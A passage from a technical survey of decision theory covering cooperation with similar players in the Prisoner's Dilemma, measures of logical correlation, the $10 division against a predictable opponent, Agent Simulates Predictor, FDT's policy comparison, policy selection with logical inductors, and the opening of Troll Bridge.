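|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact twins** | 100% | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| **Match 80% of the time** | 80% | 20% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| **Match 70% of the time** | 70% | 30% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| **Friendly but weakly correlated** | 90% | 60% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

If the other player matches your choice with the same probability whatever you do, you should cooperate only when that probability is above 75%. In the last row, you should defect even though your opponent is friendly, because most of their cooperation would happen even if you defected.

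Suppose the other player reasons exactly as you do with probability *s*, and otherwise chooses in some unrelated way and cooperates with probability *c*. Then *p* is *s* + (1 − *s*)*c* and *q* is (1 − *s*)*c*, so *p* − *q* is *s*. You should cooperate if the other player is more likely than not to reason as you do, whatever the value of *c*.

The threshold changes with the payoffs. Suppose each player can take $1,000 or leave it, and gets $1,000,000 if the other player leaves theirs. Leaving the $1,000 is then better whenever *p* − *q* exceeds 0.001, which is also the condition for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Steven Brams connected the Prisoner's Dilemma to Newcomb's problem in 1975, and Lewis described the dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). José Luis Bermúdez later challenged this view, and Céspedes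 defended it in *There are replicas and replicas* (2013).

Lewis did not require the other prisoner to be a perfect replica. He noted that even a poor replica may have some predictive power, and that one-boxers and two-boxers still disagree when the predictor is quite unreliable. How reliable the replica must be depends on the stakes. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 50.05%, as in Newcomb's problem.

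Lewis himself thought it was rational to defect. A causal agent gives *p* and *q* the same value, so no degree of similarity will make it cooperate. Leslie (1991) complained that Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points. Leslie imagined a universe with two halves, where an exact double in the other half does whatever he does. To kill a bird there, he only has to throw a stone here. He called this "quasi-causing" and considered it just as good as causing for getting things done. This is persuasive for an exact double, but you can't be sure that a player who matches you 80% of the time will do what you do.

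### Why proofs say little about similar players

A proof-based agent can easily solve the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact twin. If the world program calls A() for both players, PA proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. The same is true if the second player runs different code that PA can prove equivalent to A().

Suppose instead that the second player runs an unrelated program, B(), which takes no input and returns "cooperate". PA can prove that B() cooperates, because a record of the run can be checked in PA. It then proves that A() would get 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so an agent that acts on these two proofs defects. PA also proves "if A() cooperates, then B() cooperates", but only because B() cooperates anyway, so this conditional is true however different the two programs are.

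Partial similarity doesn't change these proofs. B() might agree with A() on 80% of problems of this kind, but on this problem it has only one output. PA can prove what that output is, but not that it has an 80% chance of matching A()'s.

If the agent doesn't have B()'s code at all, PA usually can't prove what either action pays, and the oracle agent described earlier gives up. The modeller could fill the gap with a weighted sum, as for the fallible predictor in Newcomb's problem:

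U() = *s* × U_twin() + (1 − *s*) × U_stranger()

In U_twin() the other player runs A(), and in U_stranger() the other player makes a fixed move. PA then proves that cooperating is better whenever *s* is above 1/2. But, as before, the modeller has to supply the weight.

### Attempts to measure logical correlation

An intuition-based agent needs a way to arrive at *p* and *q*. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over its exact copies, and that this control drops off sharply as other agents become less similar. They ask how that would work. *Logical Correlation*, by the blogger niplav, attempts an answer by proposing a formula for how similar two programs' computations are.

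The post starts from two examples. In the first, your twin has a slightly longer fingernail, so the two of you are no longer the same algorithm, but you still have good reason to cooperate. In the second, a different program gives the same answers as you for completely different reasons, so a slight change in the problem would make it act differently, and you have much less control over what it does.

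The programs in niplav's formula run on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The formula compares the two final tapes, then works backwards through the earlier ones:

distance = *d*(*o*₁, *o*₂) + 1 − exp(−Σ γᵏ*d*ₖ)

Here *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the outputs, *d* gives the distance between two strings as a whole number, and *d*ₖ is the distance between the two tapes *k* steps before the end. The factor γ gives less weight to earlier steps. A small distance means a high logical correlation, and every program is at distance 0 from itself.

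The part of the formula that compares earlier tapes is always less than 1, while any difference in output adds at least 1, so the output always matters more than how a program reached it. Suppose one program runs your algorithm and then reverses the answer, while another reaches your answer by an unrelated route. The formula treats the second program as more similar to you, although your decision has far more control over the first. niplav recognises this problem and accepts it for now.

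In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reversing program defects if you cooperate and cooperates if you defect. So *p* is 0, *q* is 1, and you should certainly defect. The correlation is very strong but negative. A commenter asked why niplav wanted a distance, since ordinary correlations can be positive, negative or zero.

The formula has other faults. It counts a program that does exactly what yours does on a reversed tape as very different from yours. It also requires running both programs first, so an agent that is still deciding can't use it without already knowing its own output.

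niplav's second formula estimates how much each cell of the tape contributes to the output. It does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. It then rearranges the cells of one tape to find the best match with the other. This handles reversed tapes, but niplav thinks it permits too many rearrangements. It also fails when two programs compute the two halves of an answer in opposite orders.

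Another option is mutual information. One would start both programs from many different tapes and measure how much each program's history reveals about the other's. niplav suspects this could be the right definition, but it would require many runs.

Similarity may also be the wrong thing to measure. Another commenter says that programs almost never control each other, and instead coordinate by agreeing to follow a third program, or "contract", that is identical for both. If so, two programs could be very different overall and still be perfectly correlated on one decision.

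Even with a good measure of distance, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would need a rule for converting a distance of, say, 0.4 into the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does. The post by niplav doesn't provide one.

### Judging correlations without source code

Wei Dai raises a more basic difficulty in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. UDT assumes that the agent has access to its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so working out its correlation with another agent is a well-defined mathematical problem. Dai asks how people, who lack such access, should reason about these correlations. As far as he knows, nobody has found a definitive solution.

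People can treat their own choice as evidence about what others do. Suppose you have no idea what share of players cooperate and consider every share equally likely. Your own choice is then a sample of one. If you cooperate, the probability that the next player cooperates is 2/3, and if you defect, it is 1/3. This difference of 1/3 is too small to justify cooperating, since defecting has an expected payoff of 1.67 and cooperating 1.33. If you have already watched *n* other people play, the difference falls to 1/(*n* + 3), because your own choice adds less evidence when you already know how others have played.

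An updateless agent might not count the correlation between two similar people's choices, because it can come from something like a shared upbringing, without either person's reasoning depending on the other's.

Even an updateless agent that has found the right probabilities may do worse than the agents around it. Dai's post describes a population in which most agents follow UDT or a similar theory and a few follow CDT. Random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and neither player knows which theory the other follows.

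If 90% of the population is updateless, each updateless agent has a 90% chance of meeting another, so it cooperates and gets 1.8 on average. The causal agents defect and get 2.8. An updateless agent still has no reason to defect, because if its algorithm returned "defect", all the other updateless agents would defect too and everyone would get 1. But if agents with higher payoffs became more common, the share of causal agents would grow until only half the population was updateless, and cooperating would then no longer do better than defecting.

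### Whether knowing your reasons removes the correlation

Suppose both players always come from the same town. In half the towns 90% of people cooperate, and in the other half only 10% do. Across all the towns, 82% of cooperators have a partner who cooperates, compared with 18% of defectors. This difference of 64 percentage points seems large enough to justify cooperating.

But people usually know which town they live in. In a friendly town, your partner has a 90% chance of cooperating whatever you do, so you get 1.8 on average by cooperating and 2.8 by defecting. In an unfriendly town, you get 0.2 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting. Once you know your town, your own choice is no longer evidence about your partner's. Philosophers say that the town "screens off" your choice from your partner's.

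Defenders of EDT have used this idea to deal with the smoking lesion problem. If the lesion works by causing an urge to smoke, a smoker who notices the urge already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. This is called the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of the urge. The same reasoning also supports an objection to cooperating with similar players. If you know your own beliefs, desires and inclinations, you already know whatever they reveal about the other player, so your choice should reveal nothing more.

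This objection fails for exact twins, because they share the computation that produces the choice as well as the influences that precede it. You can know all your beliefs and desires without knowing what you will conclude from them, just as you can know that two calculators are working on the same sum without knowing the answer. Until you have decided, your choice is evidence about your twin's. If you knew your reasons well enough to deduce your choice beforehand, you would have the problem from the five-and-ten case, since considering the other choice would mean asking what follows from something you knew to be false.

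The objection is stronger when the players are only similar. They may resemble each other mostly in their inclinations, which they already know about, and only a little in the reasoning they have yet to do. Suppose that in the example of the towns there is also a 30% chance that your partner reasons exactly as you do. If you didn't know your town, *p* − *q* would be about 0.75, and you would cooperate. Once you know it, *p* − *q* is 0.3, and you should defect. The relevant probabilities are therefore those that take account of everything you know about yourself, and they may be much closer together than those in the raw statistics.

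It isn't clear how an agent could take account of *everything* that influences its choice. An evidential agent that did so might two-box and defect against its twin, as a causal agent does. Anyone who likes EDT because its agents cooperate with their twins would then lose that reason.

### When the players disagree about the correlation

Suppose Ann estimates *p* − *q* at 0.6 and Bob estimates it at 0.4. Ann cooperates, Bob defects, and Ann gets nothing. If Ann had known Bob's estimate, she would have expected him to defect and lowered her own estimate. Each player judges the correlation as part of reaching a decision, so a disagreement about it is evidence that they don't reason alike.

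Shared estimates can also be self-confirming. If Ann and Bob both expect a strong correlation, they both cooperate, and this seems to prove them right. If they both expect a weak one, they both defect. Ann then doesn't learn what Bob would have done if she had cooperated, and Bob doesn't learn the same about Ann, so a mistaken estimate could last indefinitely, as it did for the module that always led its agent to two-box.

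Ann and Bob might even make different choices while agreeing on all the probabilities. Ann needs to know how likely Bob is to cooperate if she does, whereas Bob needs to know how likely Ann is to cooperate if he does. Suppose they both accept the following:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 50% | 30% |
| **Ann defects** | 0% | 20% |

For Ann, *p* is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and *q* is 0, so she cooperates. For Bob, *p* is 100% and *q* is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, so he defects. Their shared beliefs therefore lead to an outcome they had given only a 30% probability.

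If the agents could talk first, they might pool what they know. Agents using logical inductors could combine the traders from both markets and give the most influence to those with the best records. They could also save effort by exchanging a few rules of thumb. However, as in the five-and-ten problem, a trader's record may provide little evidence about actions that nobody takes.

### Players who can see how similar they are

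The players would have less to disagree about if someone told them how similar they were. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which two people each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Before acting, each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are, and no other information about its opponent.

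In the simplest example, a policy is a threshold. It cooperates if the number it receives is at or below the threshold and defects otherwise. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If one player submits 0.5 and the other 0.75, the gap is 0.25, so the first policy cooperates with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.5.

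If both players submit 1, both policies always cooperate. With the payoffs used here, neither player can do better by submitting something else. If one player submits 0.9 instead, the gap rises to 0.1, so that player's policy cooperates 80% of the time and the other player's cooperates 90%. The player who submitted 0.9 gains 0.2 by defecting more often and loses 0.2 because the other policy also defects more often.

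The exact tie comes from the cooperation threshold of 1/2. When a player lowers their threshold, this reduces the other policy's probability of cooperating by half as much as it reduces their own policy's, which is the smallest response that makes cooperation worthwhile. If the other player's cooperation were worth more than 2, lowering the threshold would be a mistake.

Two policies that always defect are also in equilibrium, as are two policies with any shared threshold between 0 and 1. Multiplying the noise by 100 does not change how much the players can cooperate, because they can multiply their thresholds by 100 too. The shape of the noise does matter. If it follows a bell curve, the players are in equilibrium only when they share a threshold no higher than the middle of the curve, so each policy cooperates at most half the time.

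Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, players can sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows for programs that read each other's code. These include lopsided outcomes, such as one where the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates only two-thirds of the time.

The measure that supports this outcome is strange because it rates two different policies as identical and two copies of the first policy as different. Oesterheld and colleagues rule out such measures by requiring, among other things, that copies always look at least as similar as any other pair. In symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff. Otherwise, the player who was doing worse could copy the other's policy and do better.

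To test whether learning systems could reach such equilibria, they trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. A network cooperated by imitating one mathematical function and defected by imitating another, and it could also do something in between. Each network received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks took turns adjusting to each other.

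In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks ended up close to mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents, and in 26 of these the networks then settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to full defection.

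The first stage of training gave the networks roughly the policy they needed, and they cooperated less once they started adjusting to each other. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of cooperation can partly survive when each network pursues its own payoff, but the networks didn't discover it on their own.

The model also leaves open what an agent should believe about its own choice. Even a causal agent might submit a cooperative policy, as with FairBot. Oesterheld and colleagues take the point of view of the people who submit the policies to avoid the philosophical problems that arise for the agent.

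### Programs that receive a belief about their opponent

A program might have more information about its opponent than a single number but less than the full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief, a list of programs the opponent might be running, with a probability for each.

Their version of DupocBot goes through the list and searches for a proof that each program would cooperate if it knew it was facing this DupocBot. It adds up the probabilities of the programs that pass, and cooperates if the total is at least α, which they call the caution parameter. Suppose α is 80%, and the belief assigns 50% to another copy of the program, 35% to CooperateBot and 15% to DefectBot. If the searches are long enough to find the proofs for the first two, the total is 85% and the program cooperates. Unlike the original DupocBot, this version can be exploited, because the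 opponent might be DefectBot.

This rule differs from the cooperation threshold. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator loses 1. An agent that maximised its expected payoff would cooperate if *p* − *q* were above 1/3. The rule with α depends only on how likely the opponent is to cooperate, not on whether it would cooperate even if the program defected. A program certain that it faced CooperateBot would therefore cooperate, even though *p* and *q* would both be 1.

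Duclaux and colleagues tested the eight programs from their earlier analysis at different levels of transparency, defined as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. They used two types of signal, one based on how differently programs behave and the other on how much their code differs.

More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate fully. When α was 0.5, full cooperation became possible in equilibrium at a transparency of 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about code. When α was 0.8, signals about behaviour led only to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. When α was 1, full cooperation required full transparency.

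These results assume that the proof searches in the unresolved pairings fail. If they succeed, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but it does not begin at a single point. The jump between 0.47 and 0.48 may also arise partly because the model has only eight programs, all with the same fixed level of caution.

Knowing more about an opponent doesn't always help players cooperate. Suppose each player can always replace their program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move the player prefers. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, as long as players don't choose their programs at random, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, two players might learn that their programs come from the same company. If the company also sells a program that defects, and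 neither player can tell which one the other has submitted, the shared origin gives them no reason to cooperate.

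## Dividing ten with a player you can predict

An agent that can predict the other player perfectly may do worse than one that can't. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example, credited to Slepnev, in which a UDT agent divides up to $10 with a human whose moves it can predict perfectly, and the human gets $9.

### Why the agent settles for one

Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither player gets anything. For example, players who write 4 and 3 get $4 and $3, but two players who both write 6 get nothing.

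The UDT agent can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know exactly how UDT works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. So he writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

The agent's side is easier to follow if the human is replaced with a program that takes no input and returns 9. PA proves that the program returns 9, so it also proves what the agent would get for each number: $1 for writing 1, and nothing for writing any other number. The agent searches from the best outcome down. As in the five-and-ten problem, this order protects it from misleading proofs if PA is sound, so the first proof it finds is that writing 1 pays $1.

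Writing 1 is the right choice against a program that always returns 9. The payoff depends only on the number the agent writes, so the problem is fair, and no agent could get more than $1. Getting less than your opponent doesn't mean that you chose badly, though Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor "loses" to the "dumber" player. The real difficulty is that the human wrote 9 because he expected the agent to give way. He would presumably have asked for less if he had expected a refusal.

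He doesn't need to be certain of this. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* considers a smaller game in which two players divide 3 and each asks for 1 or 2. Asking for 1 always pays 1. Asking for 2 pays 2 if the other player foresees it and gives way, and nothing otherwise, so it is the better choice when the prediction is more likely to be right than wrong. In the full game, if the agent foresees a demand for $9 with probability *p* and otherwise writes $5, demanding $9 is worth 9*p* dollars on average. That is more than a safe $5 when *p* is above about 56%.

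Readers of that post thought the game was closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If your opponent can foresee what you'll do, you can win just by deciding not to swerve. One reader added that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver. Another replied that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose, not because it is stupid. The human in Slepnev's game does have something to lose. If he knew that the agent was going to write 9, he would write 1, but he never faces that choice because he can't simulate the agent.

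### Whether a better agent would refuse

In an online discussion of the game, one commenter doubted that a powerful UDT agent would give in to a demand for 9. Informally, a UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Before the game, it would have wanted to commit to refusing such demands, since people who expect a refusal have no reason to make them.

Another commenter replied that a proof-based UDT agent does give way, by definition. They agreed that we want a decision theory that reasons as the first commenter had described, but asked whether anyone could write down an algorithm that does so. The second commenter added that most people already agree about the philosophy, and that the difficult part is turning it into mathematics.

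A program that refuses by always writing 5 is easy to write, but a general procedure that works out when refusing is worthwhile is harder. Suppose a share *r* of opponents would demand 9 from an agent that gives way, but only 5 from one that always writes 5. The rest demand 9 from everyone. Giving way always earns $1, while refusing earns an average of 5*r* dollars, so the agent should refuse if *r* is above 20%.

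A proof-based agent can't arrive at this calculation by itself. It faces one particular opponent whose number PA can prove, so "if A() returns 5, the human writes 9" is a theorem regardless of why the human writes 9. He does so because of UDT's reputation, without running A(). If he had instead run A() and written down whatever was left over, PA would prove that writing 10 pays $10, and the agent would take everything. An estimating agent could refuse if its module returned a high enough value of *r*, but the informal argument doesn't establish that it would.

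The agent must also decide how much to insist on. Any two numbers that add up to exactly 10 are in equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only their own number. If one player refuses less than $5 and the other refuses less than $6, both get nothing. According to a comment on *Which decision theory should we use?*, the choice between equilibria is often indeterminate, and settling it requires looking outside the game at the situation that produced it. Two agents that both look for the best symmetrical outcome could agree on $5 each, but looking for that outcome doesn't help against a human who follows a different rule.

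The question is still in dispute. In *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, one participant says that there is no known problem in which FDT decides wrongly. Another responds with a list of open problems for UDT that Slepnev wrote 13 years earlier. A separate comment addresses the problems on that list using infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that can't reduce their uncertainty to a single probability distribution. The commenter expects such agents, at least in repeated games, to reach outcomes that waste almost nothing and give each player more than they could guarantee alone. That wouldn't rule out the human getting $9, because a split of $9 and $1 uses the whole $10 and gives both players something, while neither can guarantee anything alone, since the other might write 10.

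### Agent Simulates Predictor

In 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem with the same difficulty, called "Agent Simulates Predictor". The agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but she can reason about it well enough to forecast its choice correctly. The agent can simulate her, so it can work out whether box B is full. Once it knows, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty. The agent therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000, when an agent with less computing power might have got $1,000,000.

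The formal model in *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* uses two proof systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory, is stronger than PA and can prove that PA is sound. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and acts on the first proof it finds. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills box B only if she proves that the agent one-boxes.

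Suppose the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a length limit *N*, while the predictor searches PA proofs of any length. The agent then one-boxes and gets the million:

1. ZFC proves that PA is sound. So if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, the agent does one-box.
2. The agent's search always ends. So if the agent one-boxes, PA can prove it by checking a record of the whole run.
3. ZFC therefore proves that box B is full if and only if the agent one-boxes.
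4. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of $1,001,000. It then finds the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and acts on it.

With the two systems swapped, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length *N* and the agent searches PA proofs of any length. The predictor's search now always ends, so PA can prove whether box B is full. If it is full, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent looks for this sum first, so it two-boxes. If box B is empty, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and doesn't prove that either action pays more, so the agent still two-boxes. ZFC has a short proof that the agent two-boxes in either case, which the predictor finds, so it leaves box B empty.

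In both versions, the predictor forecasts the agent's choice correctly. The agent gets the million only when it can prove that the forecast will match its choice but can't compute the forecast first. Once it has computed the forecast, the contents of box B are like the human's 9, a fixed number that its choice doesn't affect.

An agent with a lot of computing power could in principle stop early. If it found a short proof that one-boxing leads to a full box and acted on it at once, the predictor might be able to follow its reasoning. But such a proof has to take account of how long the agent will search. Agents using early versions of proof-based UDT couldn't find one, because they had no way to know that they would use only a small part of their computing power. Such an agent might even prove that relying on a very long proof will leave it with $1,000, but it still couldn't choose to ignore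 the long proof, because its decision rule only compares the payoffs it has proved for its actions.

A simpler predictor shows how much the length of the search matters. She runs the agent for *N* steps and assumes it will two-box if it hasn't finished by then. An agent with a halting oracle does well here because the oracle answers at once. The agent therefore finishes within a fixed number of steps, and it one-boxes as long as *N* is larger than that number.

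Without an oracle, the agent has to go through possible proofs one by one. Any proof about the world program must describe that program, which contains the number *N*. If *N* is large and has no pattern, writing it down takes about log₂ *N* binary digits. There are about *N* strings of that length, so the agent needs more than *N* steps to reach the proof, and by then the predictor has given up on the agent. If *N* has a short description, such as a tower of exponents, the proof can be short too. An agent that tracks its own running time can then find the proof and one-box in time.

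### Choosing a policy before observing anything

Dai's UDT1.1 takes a step towards choosing early. UDT1 receives an input and then looks for the best output for that input. As McAllister sets it out, UDT1.1 considers every mapping *f* from possible inputs to outputs. The module now returns M(*f*, E), the probability that the programs would run as described in E if the algorithm implemented *f*. The agent computes:

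EU(*f*) = the sum, over all E, of M(*f*, E) × U(E)

The agent picks the mapping *f* with the highest total and, on receiving an input X, returns *f*(X). The calculation that picks *f* doesn't use X, so the agent could do it just once.

In Dai's game, two copies of an agent receive inputs 1 and 2 and must give different answers. There are four possible mappings from inputs to answers. Two give the same answer to both inputs and earn nothing, and the other two earn 20. The copies do the same calculation, so if they break the tie between the two winning mappings in the same way, they choose the same mapping and win. They no longer depend on a module that happens to lead to different answers for different inputs.

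*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025) finds a similar fault in FDT. Someone clones a deterministic agent and makes the two copies play a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one is a "guard" and the other an "inmate". Each copy learns its own role, but they can't communicate. The inmate's payoff comes first:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
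| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

As written, FDT's formula sets the output of the decision function for the observation the agent has actually made. The guard therefore sets the function's output on "I am the guard", while the inmate's choice comes from a separate node of the graph, the output on "I am the inmate". Neither node depends on the other, since a function can consistently give different outputs for different inputs. The guard therefore treats the inmate's choice as fixed and defects, and the inmate does the same. Adding a common source above both nodes doesn't help, because the "do" operator cuts the arrows that lead into the node it sets.

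An agent choosing a policy before it learned its role would compare four possibilities, knowing that its twin will follow the same policy:

| Policy | Payoff as guard | Payoff as inmate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| **Always defect** | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| **Cooperate only as guard** | −4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| **Cooperate only as inmate** | 6 | −5 | 0.5 |

An FDT agent that expected this game would choose always to cooperate, so it would want to stop using FDT. This is embarrassing because Yudkowsky and Soares criticise causal decision theory for giving agents the same kind of reason to abandon it.

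The commenter Menotim replied with a footnote from the FDT paper. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents in their preferred form of FDT compare policies instead of single actions, and that this matters in certain problems with more than one agent. With that change, FDT cooperates here. The post's author accepted this and added an update limiting the argument to the paper's main formulation. The argument does succeed against that formulation, and it shows that FDT must compare policies to give its intended advice.

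### Facts the agent has worked out for itself

Choosing a policy over inputs doesn't solve Agent Simulates Predictor, because the agent works out the forecast itself instead of receiving it as an input. If it does so while comparing policies, it will assume that box B is already full or already empty, and two-boxing will again look better.

This is the second obstacle Garrabrant describes in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. An agent can be updateless about what it observes without being updateless about what it computes. In his example, the agent knows a bit *b*, which is 0 or 1, while a much more powerful predictor gives each value a probability of 1/2. The agent takes $5 or $10. If *b* is 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had *b* been 0, the agent also gets a large reward.

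Suppose the reward is $100. An agent that always takes the $10 gets $10. An agent that takes the $5 when *b* is 0 and the $10 when *b* is 1 gets either $5 or $110, an average of $57.50. But an agent that already knows *b* has no reason to follow this policy. If *b* is 1, it can't affect what it would have done if *b* had been 0, so it takes the $10. If *b* is 0, there is no reward to gain, so it also takes the $10. An agent with a logical inductor learns to take the $10 almost every time.

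Occasional random exploration doesn't correct this. In Garrabrant's earlier example, exploration misled the agent because the predictor couldn't foresee it. Here the predictor can foresee when the agent will explore, but the agent still fails.

If *b* were an ordinary observation, UDT1.1 would solve the problem by going back to the agent's beliefs from before it saw *b*. But in Garrabrant's formal model, *b* reaches the agent's logical inductor the way a newly proved theorem does. A logical inductor doesn't have a fixed prior that it conditions on evidence, so there is no obvious earlier set of beliefs to go back to. Garrabrant said that nobody knew how to combine updateless choice with logical uncertainty.

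He gives poker and keeping secrets as everyday examples. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer certain questions, despite some social harm to themselves, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one. He also thinks the problem matters for an agent that can change its own decision procedure. Before it works out *b*, the agent may want to commit to taking the $5 when *b* is 0, because it knows that it won't otherwise.

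### Choosing before much has been computed

abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes choosing a policy with a logical inductor that has run for only a short time. The agent eventually runs its inductor to stage *n*, but it chooses its policy at a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*), which might be log *n*. Here a policy is a program that takes the inductor's later prices and returns an action. Roughly, the agent chooses the policy *p* with the highest value of:

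E at stage *f*(*n*) [ U | the agent's policy is *p* ]

The agent therefore still uses everything it learns by stage *n*, but in a way it decided beforehand. It also picks a policy at random now and then to learn what other policies lead to. The set of policies has to grow slowly, or the early inductor might have poor estimates for most of them.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, three stages matter:

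- At stage *f*(*n*), the agent chooses its policy.
- At stage *g*(*n*), the predictor makes her forecast.
- At stage *n*, the agent acts.

By stage *n* the agent knows the predictor's exact forecast. But if *f*(*n*) is small enough compared with *g*(*n*), the agent chooses its policy before it knows the forecast, and the predictor can work out which policy it chose. The early inductor can then learn that predictable one-boxing goes with a full box. If the predictor fills box B in proportion to her confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent chooses a policy of always one-boxing. If she fills it whenever her confidence is at least 95%, the agent one-boxes with a probability just above 95%. If *f*(*n*) is so large that the agent already knows the forecast when it chooses its policy, the original problem returns.

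The proof-based model needed a predictor with stronger axioms and an agent with more computing power. A logical inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger proof systems, so in abramdemski's version the predictor and the agent differ only in how long they run.

Policy selection also handles counterfactual mugging when the coin is a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. Before the agent knows the digit, paying $100 in one case to receive $10,000 in the other is worth $4,950 on average, assuming a perfect predictor. The agent therefore learns to pay, as long as the inductor at stage *f*(*n*) can't work out the digit. If it can, the agent knows it has lost and keeps the $100.

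Slowing the growth of *f* lets this method handle easier digits, but the agent then chooses with cruder beliefs and takes longer to settle on sensible policies. In abramdemski's words, it has "to accept crazier possibilities". Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide then what to do about them, and abramdemski replied that an inductor in its initial state couldn't recognise them sensibly.

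The right moment to choose also depends on how the modeller writes down the problem. In another example, a creator runs an agent only if she can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Under policy selection, the agent plants them if it chooses before it knows whether it exists. If the modeller gives the inductor sensory data or axioms about the agent from the beginning, the agent can infer that it exists before it chooses, and policy selection may fail.

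For these reasons abramdemski calls policy selection a "dirty trick". The agent must choose its policy after its beliefs have become reasonable but before it learns anything it would do better to ignore, and the theory gives no way to identify that point. The favourable results describe only what the agent does as *n* grows without limit, so they don't determine the best *f* for any particular decision.

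Richard Ngo suggested adding a level, so that the inductor at stage *f*(*f*(*n*)) decides how to use the inductor at stage *f*(*n*), which then decides how to use the one at stage *n*. Martín Soto replied that this helps in particular cases but leaves the trade-off in place, since the earliest stage now makes sillier decisions. He argued that no general solution exists, because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information, and so reacted to it, or if it started with the right beliefs by luck. abramdemski would prefer to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about, which would bring a kind of verdict intuition into the agent's design.

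The choice of *f* affects what counts as a consequence of the agent's decision. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* argues that there is a series of accounts of what would happen if the agent chose differently, one for each amount of computation, and that no single account is the correct one. The contents of box B depend on the agent's policy in an early account but not in a later one.

In the division of $10, an agent using policy selection could refuse the human's demand if it chose its policy before working out his number and believed that he would respond to that policy. But if both players select policies this way, each has a reason to choose before the other. Suppose one agent settles on demanding 9 very early, and the other's inductor runs long enough to work this out before choosing. The second agent then faces a fixed 9, as the UDT agent did, and the best it can do is write 1.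 abramdemski expects play between such agents to change dramatically when they use different functions *f*, but doesn't work out how.

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* treats this as a general problem about how two UDT agents could predict and trust each other. Most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium assume that they learn by playing the game repeatedly, in reality or in imagination. An agent that commits early has less chance to learn which equilibrium it is in. It gets the $1,000 in Agent Simulates Predictor if it chooses late, but if it chooses early, it may demand $9 of the $10 from another agent that has just committed to the same demand.

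## Troll Bridge and the return of proof problems in probabilistic agents

A problem called Troll Bridge suggests that the Löbian arguments that mislead proof-based agents can also mislead agents that act on probabilities, even though a probabilistic agent doesn't need to prove that an action is good before taking it.

The agent wants to get across a river. It can use a bridge or wade through the stream, which is less pleasant. A troll will blow up the bridge, with the agent on it, if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as inconsistent logic. Abram Demski tells this story in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. Crossing safely pays 10, wading pays 0 and an explosion costs 10:

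```
def U():
    if A() == "cross":
        if PA is inconsistent:
            return -10
        return 10
    return 0
```

Hardly anyone believes that PA is inconsistent, so the bridge looks safe.

### Why the proof-based agent wades

The agent that solved the five-and-ten problem by looking for the best outcome first needs only one test here, because wading certainly yields 0. It crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise it wades.

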